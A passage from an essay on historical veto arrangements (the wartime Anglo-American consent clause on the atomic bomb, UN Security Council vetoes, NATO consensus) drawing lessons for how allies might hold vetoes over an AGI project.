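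Hymans doubts, because of the timing, that Churchill already saw the bomb as the key to dealing with Stalin when he gave his consent. Churchill became excited about the bomb only on 22 July, three weeks after he consented, when he had seen the full report of the test. In 1941 he had approved the British project with the remark that he was personally quite content with existing explosives. In May 1945 he was furious that Truman had postponed the Potsdam conference, although Truman was probably waiting for the test. If Churchill had already held that view of the bomb, he would presumably have understood the delay and would not have left the paperwork waiting for seven weeks.

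Hymans' explanation starts with the people around Churchill. Anderson had studied the chemistry of uranium as a young man. In March 1944 he told Churchill that the world would have to choose between international control of atomic energy and an arms race with the Soviet Union, and asked him to brief the War Cabinet and the Chiefs of Staff. Churchill refused, scribbling "What can they do about it?" in the margin. Anderson tried again in April, without success. He and his colleagues then arranged for the Danish physicist Niels Bohr to make the case to Churchill in person. Churchill kept changing the subject and, Bohr said afterwards, "scolded us like two schoolboys." After that, they helped Bohr reach Roosevelt, who seemed sympathetic. A few weeks later, at Hyde Park, Roosevelt and Churchill rejected international control and called for enquiries into whether Bohr was leaking secrets.

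These officials worried about the use of the bomb as well as its control. They thought that if the Allies used it without warning, nobody would trust them to behave responsibly with a monopoly. On his own initiative, Lord Halifax, the ambassador in Washington, spoke to the American Secretary of War about the idea of giving Japan 48 hours' warning. Cherwell told Churchill in March 1945 that it was too late for Britain to intervene. He said the Americans would surely make some proposal of their own before they used the bomb, but they never did.

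Hymans documents these doubts convincingly with dated letters and memoranda, but his evidence about Churchill's motives is weaker. He argues that Churchill valued the joint project mainly as a step towards a lasting union of Britain and America, and didn't grasp that the bomb would change world politics until after he had agreed to its use. But he concedes that the records from before Potsdam contain little solid proof for any interpretation. One of them is evidence against his own. In a draft letter of March 1945, Churchill wrote that even six more months of secrecy would matter if it came to a showdown with Russia. Hymans attributes this remark to Churchill's loathing of Charles de Gaulle, who wanted France to have a share in the work, and notes that the letter Churchill finally sent left out the draft's strongest claims about the bomb.

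The lesson for an AGI project depends on which explanation is right. If Britain was too weak, an ally today would need to have something the United States could not do without. If Churchill's aims were close to Truman's, his veto was absorbed in Tsebelis's sense, and more leverage would have made no difference. If secrecy kept the doubters out, a treaty could require that a cabinet or parliamentary committee in the allied country see the evidence before anyone consents. All three explanations are probably partly true. Britain's veto might have mattered more if Anderson had held it, since his views were further from Washington's and he knew more about the bomb.

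Churchill also had a say over disclosure, because the agreement barred either country from telling others about the work without the other's consent. He wanted to keep France and Russia out, and told his foreign secretary so emphatically. If Roosevelt had followed Bohr's suggestion to approach the Russians, Churchill could have invoked the agreement against him. On this question Churchill was less cautious than his advisers and possibly less cautious than Roosevelt, whereas people who want allied vetoes over AGI tend to assume that the ally will be the cautious party.

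Nobody knows what would have happened if Britain had refused. Hymans finds it hard to imagine a British veto stopping a president who was determined to use the bomb, and Anderson's group never planned a veto but hoped to persuade Washington over many months. Whatever one thinks of the bombings, they were not the kind of abuse that supporters of allied vetoes fear, because Truman was not seizing power at home and both governments wanted to end a war against a common enemy. This single decision is therefore little evidence of how an ally would behave if a president used a weapon for private ends, or if several allies had to agree within a day.

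### How Congress got rid of the veto

Roosevelt had made the promise without telling Congress, which learned of it only in 1947, according to the International Churchill Society (2013). Congress was still unaware of the promise when it passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which stopped the government from sharing information on industrial uses of atomic energy until there were effective safeguards. In early 1947, Dean Acheson warned the British and Canadians that the administration might have to tell Congress about the wartime arrangements, according to Combined Policy Committee minutes published by the State Department.

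By then each side had a grievance, as the American official Gordon Arneson explains in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. In November 1945 Truman had signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation". Attlee took this to include help with the plutonium-producing reactors Britain was now planning to build, but Truman answered that the memorandum covered only basic science. The American grievance was over uranium. An interim deal of July 1946 split new ore equally between the two countries, and stocks piled up in Britain beyond its needs while the American programme ran short.

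Two Republican senators forced a decision on the matter. Arthur Vandenberg chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, which would have to consider the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme to rebuild Western Europe. Bourke Hickenlooper chaired the joint congressional committee on atomic energy. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)* records their meeting with James Forrestal in November 1947 and shows that they knew of the consent clause, though they wrongly believed that it required Canada's consent too. Robert Lovett of the State Department told them that he meant to scrap the clause. He also wanted most of Britain's 3,250 tons of uranium shipped across the Atlantic. Vandenberg asked whether the government could present uranium deliveries as part of what the United States received in return for Marshall aid. He approved of Lovett's plan, but said that if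 it failed he would have to propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain.

In a December telegram, *The Acting Secretary of State to the Secretary of State, in London*, Lovett (1947) asked George Marshall to explain the hurry over the talks to the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin. Some members of Congress were worried about uranium in connection with European aid, and Lovett wanted the talks finished before the issue could enter the debate on the aid bill.

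The British negotiators arrived with orders not to give up any of their uranium. Halfway through the talks they went home to consult ministers, and they returned ready to agree. In his *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)* to the joint committee on 21 January, Lovett (1948) attributed this to frank talk about Western security, which in his view depended on American bomb production. He was speaking to the committee that had pressed for the change, so he had good reason to present Britain's agreement as the result of persuasion. There is no proof that Vandenberg's threat decided the matter. But if Marshall passed on the message, Bevin almost certainly saw the connection with aid, which Britain badly needed.

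The new arrangement, the modus vivendi, took effect on 7 January 1948 and ended the consent clause. The United States got all the uranium from the Belgian Congo for two years, and Britain agreed to run its own stock down to little more than it needed for current work. In return the Americans would exchange information in nine areas, though Lovett assured the committee that the United States stood to learn more than it gave. The document was a minute of the Combined Policy Committee, which the Quebec Agreement had set up. Lovett's lawyers advised that such an informal arrangement did not need the Senate's approval.

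Roosevelt had avoided the Senate too, which is partly why the veto was so easy to remove. A ratified treaty would have been harder to drop, but judging by the reaction of Vandenberg and Hickenlooper, the Senate might never have ratified one that gave Britain a veto. An allied veto over AGI would face the same problem. Congress may feel no obligation to respect a veto that a president grants privately, but it may also refuse to approve one if its approval is required.

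Britain had leverage in 1947 because it held uranium that the Americans wanted. It gave up both the uranium and the veto, presumably because it needed American aid and protection more. A country that supplies chip-making equipment to an AGI project could also have leverage, but lose more than it gained by withholding the equipment.

Lovett told the senators that the clause reflected a British fear of reprisals if the United States used the bomb in Europe. The two countries' interests had been close in 1945, when the target was Japan, but they were diverging now that the likely enemy was the Soviet Union, which could reach London much more easily than Washington. The veto was about to become a real constraint, which gave the Americans a reason to get rid of it just when it might have served as a safeguard. Ganghof and Eppner found a similar pattern among domestic vetoes.

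### Truman's spoken promise

On 30 November 1950, five months into the Korean War, Truman's answers at a press conference gave the impression that he was thinking of using the bomb against China. Attlee flew to Washington. Before he arrived, Truman's advisers recommended stressing how much the United States hoped to avoid using the bomb, and making no commitment that would restrict the United States.

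On 7 December Truman made such a promise anyway. The diplomat Philip Jessup (1950) recorded what Truman told Attlee in the Cabinet Room in *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)*. Truman said that Britain and America had always been partners in this matter and that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing. Truman said no, because if a man's word was no good, writing it down would not make it any better. Attlee thanked him.

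The promise lasted about a day. On 8 December Truman left the final meeting to discuss the joint communiqué with a few advisers, including Lovett, who reminded him how strongly Vandenberg and Hickenlooper had objected to the old consent clause. In the published text, Truman said only that he hoped the world would never need the bomb and that he wished to keep the prime minister informed of developments. American officials then asked the British to delete the promise from their minutes, arguing that the president had corrected it. The British left it out of the copy they exchanged with the Americans but kept it in their own files. The only copy of Jessup's note stayed in the Secretary of State's office.

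Within seven years, Britain's right to refuse had been replaced by a president's stated wish to keep it informed. Jones (2011), in *Great Britain, the United States, and Consultation*, finds that British governments kept seeking a formal promise of consultation until 1954, while the Americans insisted on keeping the decision to themselves. British views still had some power to restrain American leaders, who knew that they would need allied support in a general war and had important air bases in Britain. The bases may have been worth more to Britain than the consent clause had been in 1945, although no British government could be sure of being consulted in time.

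The British public knew little of this. Attlee told the House of Commons in January 1951 that the wartime arrangements were still secret (Hansard, 1951), so voters had little chance to object to losing the veto. By 1954 the agreement was public, and Churchill, in office again, accused Labour of gambling with Britain's interests by giving it up. The Labour MP Tony Benn asked him whether he had seen statements from Truman and the White House that the agreement had never covered the hydrogen bomb, and Churchill avoided the question (Hansard, 1954). The 1943 text refers only to "Tube Alloys", the British code name for the project, and to "this agency", and the hydrogen bomb did not exist when Churchill signed it. Even if Britain had kept its veto, the Americans might have argued that it applied only to the older, weaker atomic bomb. An AGI treaty would be open to the same argument if it defined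 the systems it covered by how developers build them today.

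## The veto in the UN Security Council

Britain had only one occasion to use its veto over the bomb. The five governments with a veto in the UN Security Council have used theirs more than 320 times since 1946, so the Council provides far more evidence of how governments use such a power. It is an imperfect model for an AGI project, because its veto holders include rivals with nuclear weapons aimed at each other, and a group of American allies would presumably agree more often. But the United States is one of the five, so the record includes what it does when other governments want to stop it or its friends.

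### The rule and the reasons for it

The Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent, and the General Assembly, where all 193 UN members have a vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms. Any decision that is not procedural needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member. A permanent member can let a proposal pass without endorsing it by abstaining.

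In Tsebelis's terms, each of the five permanent members is a veto player, and the elected members together count as a sixth. Even when all five permanent members agree, they need four more votes, so any seven elected members can block them by abstaining.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on the veto rule at the Yalta conference in February 1945. *Living with the Veto* (2026), by the research group Security Council Report, explains their reasons. In the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, any member of the Council could block action, and the great powers blamed this for the League's gridlock. They wanted fewer vetoes but insisted on keeping their own. The League had faltered without the United States, and a veto would encourage the strongest states to join the UN and stay. The new Council would also be able to order military action, and no great power wanted others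 to commit its forces against its will.

Smaller states objected that the veto violated the equality of sovereign states, and that naming the permanent members in the Charter would make it hard to adapt when power shifted. Tom Connally, an American senator at the San Francisco conference, replied that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto. But he said they would also have to report, "We tore up the Charter!", and he then tore up his copy.

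The five permanent members also protected the veto from later reformers, a protection that Britain's consent clause lacked. Amending the Charter requires ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five, so each can block an amendment that would remove its veto.

### Counting vetoes

*Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) counts 320 vetoes on 265 proposals up to 7 April 2026. Russia and China jointly vetoed another draft in September and Russia vetoed one alone in October, which brings the total to 323 vetoes on 267 proposals by early December.

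| Permanent member | All vetoes | Of these, on applications to join the UN | Since 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, including the Soviet Union | 158 | 51 | 44 |
| United States | 94 | 7 | 27 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| China | 23 | 2 | 20 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Other counts differ, mostly because of their methods. Security Council Report also counts 320 vetoes, but as of the end of 2025, because it includes two vetoes of candidates for Secretary-General in private meetings. A joint veto by Russia and China counts as two vetoes but blocks only one draft. In *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace* (2025), Sievers and Daws argue for excluding votes on membership applications, since the Soviet Union vetoed some applicants several times. Without membership votes and private votes, Russia's lead over the United States falls from 64 vetoes to 20. Some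 differences have no obvious explanation. Security Council Report puts Soviet vetoes during the Cold War at 96, whereas the *Overview* lists 114 under the Soviet Union's name.

Every count shows that vetoes have become more common. Permanent members blocked ten drafts in the 1990s, when the United States had no serious rival. From 2015 to 2024 they blocked 37, more than in the previous 25 years combined. If amendments are included, they blocked 16 proposals in the five years to the end of 2021 and 24 in the nearly five years since. The annual number peaked at seven in 2024, the most since 1986, then fell to four in 2025, with three so far in 2026.

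None of these totals includes threatened vetoes. If a permanent member signals that it will vote no, the sponsors may weaken their draft or never submit it. Diplomats call this a pocket veto. Security Council Report lists Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan among the places where such threats prevented meaningful action, but it says these threats are very hard to document, particularly when a government only hints.

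The Strait of Hormuz crisis produced an unusually clear example of a draft resolution weakened to avoid a veto. Iran had largely closed the strait to shipping, and the Gulf states wanted the Council to authorise force to protect it. Bahrain's draft no longer included that authorisation when it came to a vote on 7 April 2026, according to Agence France-Presse's *Russia, China veto UN resolution on reopening Strait of Hormuz* (2026). The sponsors had repeatedly watered it down in the hope that Russia and China would abstain, as Lederer and Amiri report in *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution* (2026), but both vetoed it. The table above includes the two vetoes but not the concessions that preceded them.

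### Does the veto restrain the governments that hold it?

Under the Charter, a state may use force only in self-defence or with the Council's authorisation. In principle, this gives each permanent member a veto over military action by the other four. In practice, a permanent member that wants to attack another country rarely asks the Council first. The Council usually takes up the attack after it has begun, and the attacker can then veto a resolution to condemn or stop it.

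On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, eleven Security Council members voted for a draft resolution that deplored the aggression. Russia cast the only vote against it, and this veto defeated the draft. In September Russia vetoed a condemnation of the referendums it had organised in occupied parts of Ukraine. The Soviet Union vetoed a condemnation of its invasion of Afghanistan in January 1980, and the United States, Britain and France vetoed a condemnation of the American invasion of Panama in December 1989.

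The Charter contains a partial remedy in Article 27(3), which requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully, but not when it votes on sanctions or force. Members complied eight times between 1946 and 1951. One scholar found sixteen violations between 1952 and 1990, and compliance has been extremely rare since 1960. When Russia vetoed a draft resolution on its planned referendum in Crimea in 2014, no Council member raised the rule. Security Council Report suggests that the other permanent members may have stayed silent to protect their own right to vote in similar cases.

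Liechtenstein and thirteen other states are trying to revive the UN Charter's obligation for parties to a dispute to abstain from certain votes. On 27 March 2026 they circulated a draft General Assembly resolution that would define "party to a dispute", according to Security Council Report's *April 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). An AGI treaty could likewise bar a government from voting on its own misuse of the system. The Charter's rule probably failed because no independent body decided which governments it applied to, and the treaty would need one.

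Permanent members also use their vetoes to protect their partners. Since 2011 Russia has vetoed eighteen drafts on the civil war in Syria, whose government it supported with air strikes from 2015. The drafts included a referral to the International Criminal Court and several attempts to keep cross-border aid going. China joined Russia in vetoing ten of them, and every veto it has cast since 2007 has accompanied a Russian one. China's vetoes therefore resemble the harmless fourth veto in the earlier example, since Russia would have blocked the drafts anyway, although Russia may have found it easier to do so with China's support.

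The United States has used most of its vetoes to protect Israel. Between October 2023 and September 2025 it vetoed six drafts and one amendment on the war in Gaza, most of them calling for a ceasefire. All fourteen other members voted for the last three drafts. American diplomats objected that the drafts did not condemn Hamas, or did not make a ceasefire depend on the release of hostages. But in March 2024 the United States abstained, allowing a resolution that demanded a ceasefire during Ramadan to pass.

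A permanent member that wants authorisation but cannot get it may act anyway. In 1999 NATO governments attacked Yugoslavia over Kosovo without a Council vote because they expected Russia and possibly China to veto authorisation. Two days after the bombing began, a Russian-backed draft demanding that it stop got only three votes. In March 2003 the United States, Britain and Spain withdrew a draft that would have opened the way to an invasion of Iraq. France had said it would veto the draft, and the sponsors may not have had the nine votes they needed anyway. The invasion began a few days later. The United States and Britain argued that older resolutions already authorised it, but most other members rejected that argument. Neither of these expected vetoes appears in the table, because neither was cast.

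The veto did have some effect on the Americans. The Bush administration spent months seeking the Council's support on Iraq, and the failure to get it made the war harder to defend at home and abroad, especially for Britain. Governments may also have decided against other attacks because they expected to be refused, and those cases can't be counted. But the lack of permission did not stop a permanent member that had the forces it needed and wanted badly enough to use them.

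### The case for the veto

The veto's defenders mostly argue that it keeps the great powers in the UN and prevents the UN from starting a war between them, not that it makes the Council effective. In 1945 the sponsors of the Charter said in a joint statement that the permanent members could not be expected to accept an obligation to act on a decision they had disagreed with. On this view, it was better for the Council to do nothing about Hungary in 1956, or Ukraine in 2022, than to vote for a war with a nuclear power and then either fight it or lose all credibility.

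The League's history gives this argument some support. Its Covenant excluded the parties to a dispute when members voted on a report about it. In February 1933 the League's Assembly voted 42 to one to adopt a report that refused to recognise the state Japan had set up in Manchuria. Japan cast the vote against, which did not count. Its delegation walked out, and its government gave notice of withdrawal a month later. By contrast, no permanent member of the Security Council has left the UN.

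Another test came in June 1950, when North Korea invaded the South. The Soviet Union was boycotting the Council because the Nationalist government in Taiwan still held China's seat, so it was not there to veto the resolutions supporting South Korea's defence. The war brought American troops into battle with Communist China and included secret combat between American and Soviet pilots. The veto was meant to prevent this kind of clash. But a Soviet veto might also have hindered the successful defence of South Korea, although Truman had begun sending help before the main vote.

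The evidence that the veto has prevented war is much weaker than the evidence that it has kept the great powers in the UN. The United States and the Soviet Union had another reason to avoid fighting, since each could destroy the other with nuclear weapons. The veto and nuclear deterrence have coexisted for nearly all of the UN's history, so it is hard to separate their effects.

Russia instead argues that the veto forces Council members to compromise, which sometimes happens. After Russia vetoed a twelve-month renewal of cross-border aid to Syria in July 2022, the Council agreed within days to a six-month renewal. Denmark partly credited the elected members for the agreement. But the members who wanted a longer renewal had to accept Russia's terms because the aid operation's authorization was about to expire.

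For an AGI project, the most important argument for the veto is that the United States would be more likely to join and stay if nobody could overrule it. But the United States could then veto a decision to stop its own abuses.

### Oversight that expires

A veto normally preserves whatever is already in place. But the Council gives many of its missions and inspectors a fixed term, and a veto of the renewal closes them down. Oversight therefore ends by default, and a government that dislikes being watched can wait for the term to expire.

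In 2014 the Council authorised the UN to bring aid into Syria through four border crossings without the Syrian government's consent. Each authorisation expired unless the Council renewed it, and Russia cared less than the other members about keeping the crossings open, which gave it the same advantage as Romer and Rosenthal's official. The Council cut the four crossings to two in January 2020 and to one that July. In July 2023 Russia vetoed a nine-month renewal for the last crossing, and the authorisation lapsed. The UN then had to rely on the Syrian government's permission.

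A veto can also end an investigation by blocking its renewal. In October 2017 Russia vetoed a renewal for the team that identified who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Two days later the team blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack that had killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia vetoed two more attempts to extend the team's mandate in November, and the team shut down.

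On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. Since 2009 the panel had reported on how North Korea evaded the sanctions and who helped. Thirteen members voted for renewal and China abstained. The panel's mandate ended on 30 April. Russia had wanted a time limit on the sanctions themselves, and Western governments suspected that it also wanted to stop reports on its purchases of North Korean weapons. The sanctions had no expiry date, so they stayed in force without the panel. Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, later set up their own monitoring team, which has no UN mandate.

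The Council lost another panel in September 2026, when Russia and China vetoed a US proposal to extend for one year the mandate of the experts who were to monitor sanctions on Iran. Eleven members voted in favour on 17 September, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained, as Lederer reports in *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). The mandate ran out on 26 September. The American delegation accused the two countries of trying "to stifle reporting that implicates their own activities", according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). China blamed the impasse on the American withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal and on two rounds of strikes against Iran during negotiations.

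It is unclear how much monitoring ended. The Americans said after the vote that they would stop trying to establish the panel and would concentrate on finding a chair for the sanctions committee, so the panel may never have been fully set up.

The Western Sahara mission was more substantial, with 534 authorized personnel and a budget of more than $62 million. The UN sent it in 1991 to monitor a ceasefire between Morocco and the Polisario Front, which wants independence, and to prepare a referendum that never took place. On 30 October 2026, the day before the mission's mandate expired, the Council voted on two plans for the mission's future.

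The American draft would have closed the UN mission in Western Sahara anyway, on 30 April 2027, and replaced it with a political mission that would no longer prepare for a referendum. Lederer's *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (2026) reports that the draft also described autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty as the only feasible solution. Eleven members supported it and Russia vetoed it. Russia then proposed extending the existing mandate for a year. Xinhua's *Security Council fails to renew mandate of UN mission for Western Sahara* (2026) reports three votes in favour, one against and eleven abstentions. The United States cast the vote against, but it does not count as a veto because the draft was six votes short of the nine it needed.

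The mission stopped work on 1 November after 35 years. ABC News' *UN's peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara ends after 35 years* (2026) reports that Morocco's royal palace welcomed the result, while the UN warned that fighting could escalate. Russia's ambassador blamed the members who had not supported his proposed extension. Russia's veto brought the closure forward by six months and prevented the Council from endorsing Morocco's claim. Most members probably preferred either plan to an abrupt end, but neither side would accept the other's, so the mandate expired.

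An AGI treaty might give its inspectors a renewable term so that governments can review their work. If renewal required unanimity, any member could dismiss the inspectors by refusing to renew, and the member under inspection would have the strongest motive to do so. A mandate that lasted until members voted to end it would avoid this, but would make bad inspectors hard to remove.

### The Iran snapback

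The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lifted UN sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. If Iran broke the limits, restoring the sanctions would normally require a new resolution, which Russia or China could veto. So under Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted unanimously in July 2015, the Council would vote on keeping the sanctions lifted instead of on restoring them.

Any state in the deal could notify the Council that another participant was seriously failing to keep its commitments. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If nobody proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to. If none passed within the 30 days, six earlier sanctions resolutions came back into force.

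This procedure, which diplomats called snapback, made an ordinary veto useless to Iran's friends. A Russian vote against the resolution to keep sanctions lifted would only have helped to bring them back. But Britain, France or the United States could restore the sanctions alone by vetoing that resolution, even if the other fourteen members wanted relief to continue.

Russia and China accepted this arrangement, presumably because the deal removed the sanctions at once and Resolution 2231 would expire after ten years, on 18 October 2025.

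The first attempt to use snapback failed. In August 2020 the Trump administration announced that it was triggering the process, although it had left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. Nearly all the other Council members, including Britain and France, said that the United States could not trigger snapback because it was no longer a participant in the deal. The Council's president took no action, and most governments ignored the announcement. The rule protected the decision from a veto but did not settle who could start the process.

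Britain, France and Germany were still participants when they triggered it themselves five years later:

- On 28 August 2025 they notified the Council that Iran was in serious breach, which started the 30 days. They offered to postpone the return of sanctions if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States.
- On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. It got four votes in favour and nine against, with two abstentions.
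- On 26 September Russia and China proposed extending the deal and Resolution 2231 for six months. The vote was again four to nine, with two abstentions.
- On the evening of 27 September in New York, the sanctions returned.

Britain and France voted against both drafts but did not need to veto them, because neither draft came close to the nine votes needed to pass. Neither country had therefore cast a veto since 1989. They had also acted with only three weeks left before the snapback provision expired.

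Russia and China argued that the Europeans had no right to trigger snapback because they had broken their own obligations under the deal and had skipped its procedure for resolving disputes. They say that Resolution 2231 expired on schedule on 18 October 2025. At the meeting on the expert panel in September 2026, Russia said that the Council had finished with the Iranian nuclear issue and that there was no legal basis even for discussing it. France replied that snapback had legally restored the older resolutions and that the UN Secretary-General had acknowledged this.

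No court has ruled on the dispute. The Europeans have the stronger procedural argument, since the resolution lets a participant act on what it "believes" to be a breach, and most of the Council treated their notification as valid. But two of the governments most important to Iran's trade consider the sanctions void and are therefore unlikely to enforce them.

Snapback's design also left the monitoring of sanctions open to a veto. The sanctions returned automatically, but the experts who were to monitor them returned with only a one-year mandate, and renewing it required an ordinary vote. Unable to veto the sanctions, Russia and China vetoed the renewal. They can also obstruct the sanctions committee, because it decides by consensus. The return of sanctions did not settle the nuclear dispute either. The United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, and in September Britain was still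 accusing Iran of speeding up enrichment and keeping inspectors out.

Even so, the procedure worked as its drafters intended. It let one government bring about a decision in a fixed time over the objections of two permanent members, either of which could otherwise have vetoed it. Members of an AGI project could similarly agree to relax a safety limit on condition that it would return after a set number of days unless they voted to keep it relaxed. The treaty would have to define who could trigger the return, and it would have to restore the inspectors along with the limit. If a system was already behaving dangerously, 30 days would be much too long to wait, so the limit would need to return before the vote.

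Any government that could trigger a limit on AGI by itself would have a good deal of power. An ally might use that power to protect its own companies or to extract a favour, and the others could not overrule it. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm an unnecessary limit would do.

### Ways round a deadlock

The oldest way around a Council veto dates from the Korean War. When the Soviet Union ended its boycott in August 1950, it could block any further Council action on Korea. On 3 November the General Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution, which lets the Assembly recommend what states should do, including using force, if disagreement among the permanent members prevents the Council from acting. Nine Council members can refer a matter to the Assembly, and no permanent member can veto the referral because it counts as procedural. A majority of the Assembly can also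 call an emergency session, within 24 hours if necessary. The Assembly's recommendations need a two-thirds majority and are not binding.

The Council has referred a crisis to the Assembly this way eight times, and the Assembly has invoked the procedure itself five times. The best-known success was in the Suez crisis. On 30 October 1956 Britain and France, which were about to attack Egypt alongside Israel, vetoed a call for Israel to withdraw. The next day the Council voted seven to two to send the matter to the Assembly, and Britain and France could not block the move. The Assembly demanded a ceasefire and created the UN's first large peacekeeping force, and by Christmas the British and French troops had left.

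They left mainly because the United States refused to support the falling pound until they did. In the same weeks, the Assembly used the same procedure to demand that the Soviet Union withdraw its invading troops from Hungary, but nobody had comparable leverage over Moscow, and the troops stayed. The Assembly has made only one recommendation on the use of force under the procedure. In February 1951, it asked states to assist the UN's action in Korea, where American-led forces had already been fighting for seven months.

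The Assembly has done more by creating institutions. In December 2016, after years of vetoes on Syria, it set up a body to collect evidence of war crimes there for future trials, and in 2023 it added one to trace missing people. Neither required Uniting for Peace. In November 2022, in the emergency session on Ukraine, it recommended a register of the damage Russia had caused, and the Council of Europe created one six months later. These bodies may eventually help convict perpetrators or compensate victims, but they did not stop the fighting in Syria or Ukraine. The Assembly's demand in December 2024 for an immediate ceasefire in Gaza did not stop the fighting there either.

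Since 26 April 2022, under a resolution that Liechtenstein promoted, the General Assembly must also meet within ten working days of any veto to debate the situation, unless it is already discussing it in an emergency session. The government that cast the veto may speak first. It has no duty to explain itself, but up to the end of 2025 every government that cast a veto had chosen to speak. The resolution came two months after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and its 83 sponsors included the United States, Britain and France. Security Council Report suggests that Britain and France gave up little because they had not cast a veto since 1989, and that the United States did not mind because the Assembly already debated Israel often.

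The debates have made vetoes more public, but there is no sign that they have made them rarer. Council members vetoed more proposals in 2023 than in 2022, and more again in 2024. Without the rule, there might have been even more vetoes over the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. But it seems more likely that criticism in a debate doesn't deter a government willing to veto a ceasefire against the wishes of the other fourteen members.

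The Assembly debated the Iran panel on 1 October 2026, the last day the rule allowed and five days after the panel's mandate had expired. The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, conceded that the procedure "cannot substitute for effective Security Council action", according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

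## The consensus rule in NATO

NATO decides by consensus, without a vote, so all 32 members hold a veto, whereas only five members of the UN Security Council do. An AGI project run by the United States and its allies would look more like NATO than like the Security Council, because NATO's members are on the same side and one of them supplies most of the power.

### How silence becomes consent

The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 has only one clear rule about how its members make decisions, which is that inviting a new member takes unanimous agreement. The rest is custom, which Leo Michel, who once directed NATO policy at the Pentagon, explains in a memo for the Swedish Defence Research Agency, FOI (2024). NATO describes this custom as consensus at every level, from the North Atlantic Council, where all the members sit, down to the smallest committee. Officials sound out governments long before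 a proposal reaches the Council, and governments settle most decisions at that stage. As with pocket vetoes at the UN, nobody can count the proposals dropped at that point.

When NATO needs a written decision, the chair can use the silence procedure, circulating a text that passes unless a government objects in writing by a deadline. A single objection normally sends the text back to the committee for more work. NATO does not announce which government "broke silence" by objecting, though governments sometimes leak it.

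The US Congressional Research Service's *NATO's Decision-Making Procedure* (2004) distinguishes consensus from unanimity, under which every government would have to state its support. The difference mattered to Greece in 1999, when NATO was deciding whether to bomb Yugoslavia. In polls, 95 per cent of Greeks opposed the bombing. The Greek government could hardly have voted for it, but it let the decision pass by not sending a letter of objection. Greece was then free to stay out of the combat missions, and did, because joining a consensus does not oblige a member to take part.

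The silence procedure also counts a government that misses the deadline as consenting, whereas a rule that requires a majority of all members in effect counts an absent member as voting no. Churchill's seven weeks of inattention to the atomic bomb papers could not have held up a decision taken this way, because Britain would have consented once the deadline passed. This would help an AGI project in an emergency, but it would also let a controversial decision through on a Friday evening, before anyone in an allied capital had understood it.

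The Council delegates authority in advance for decisions that can't wait even for a deadline. In January 1999 it gave NATO's Secretary General, Javier Solana, the power to order air strikes on Yugoslavia, and he used it eight weeks later. NATO's air defences also work under standing orders. When Russian drones flew into Poland on the night of 9 September 2025, Dutch and Polish fighters shot several of them down, and the Council met afterwards. The pilots did not need approval from all 32 member governments that night because the governments had settled the rules beforehand.

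### Article 5 in a day

On 12 September 2001, within 24 hours of the attacks on New York and Washington, the allies invoked Article 5 for the first time. Under that article, an attack on one member counts as an attack on all. Each of the nineteen governments could have vetoed the decision, but they reached it about as quickly as a single cabinet might have.

The allies agreed quickly because they all wanted the same thing, as the theory predicts, and also because the decision committed them to little. Article 5 lets each member choose what help it gives. The Americans had insisted on that wording in 1949 because Congress did not want an alliance declaring war on its behalf. The invocation also depended on proof that the attack had come from abroad, and the allies did not accept that proof until 2 October. Two days later they approved eight measures that the United States had requested, including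 sending NATO radar aircraft to help patrol American airspace.

NATO took a day to agree on the statement of principle and about three weeks to agree on practical help. The United States ran the war in Afghanistan itself at first, and no ally had a veto over it. An AGI council might likewise agree within hours that a model was dangerous and then spend weeks deciding what to do, unless its members had settled the response beforehand.

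### Moving the Turkish question to another room

Early in 2003 the United States asked NATO to plan for the defence of Turkey, in case Iraq attacked it during the coming American invasion. France, Germany and Belgium objected. They argued that planning would mean admitting that Iraq had obstructed the UN's weapons inspectors, which they thought unproven, and would give a pretext for war. The Secretary General, George Robertson, put the request under the silence procedure, and all three governments wrote to oppose it. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the procedure works better on a lone objector, who may not want to be seen standing apart, than on several governments objecting together.

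Turkey then asked for consultations under Article 4, which any member can do if it feels threatened. The Americans got the matter moved to the Defence Planning Committee, where France had not had a seat since leaving NATO's military structure in 1966. Germany dropped its opposition. Belgium, now the only member of the committee still opposed, proposed some amendments, and the committee's 18 members agreed late on 16 February, Robertson told a press conference (NATO, 2003). The dispute had lasted a month, according to RFE/RL (2003). NATO sent radar aircraft and Patriot air defence missiles to Turkey.

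The committee also worked by consensus, so Germany and Belgium could still veto decisions there. Leaving France out would have achieved nothing if either had kept objecting. It worked because their positions were closer to Washington's than France's was, and France had been holding the group together.

The French majority got round Mitterrand in a similar way, by passing the same measures through a procedure he could not block. If an AGI treaty gave overlapping powers to two bodies, one with all the allies and one without the ally most likely to object, a president would use the second to avoid a veto. To prevent this, the treaty could require every member's agreement before a question moved from one body to the other.

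The three governments also had no veto over the war they wanted to slow down, because the United States was going to fight it outside NATO. They could block only help for Turkey.

### Choosing targets in Kosovo

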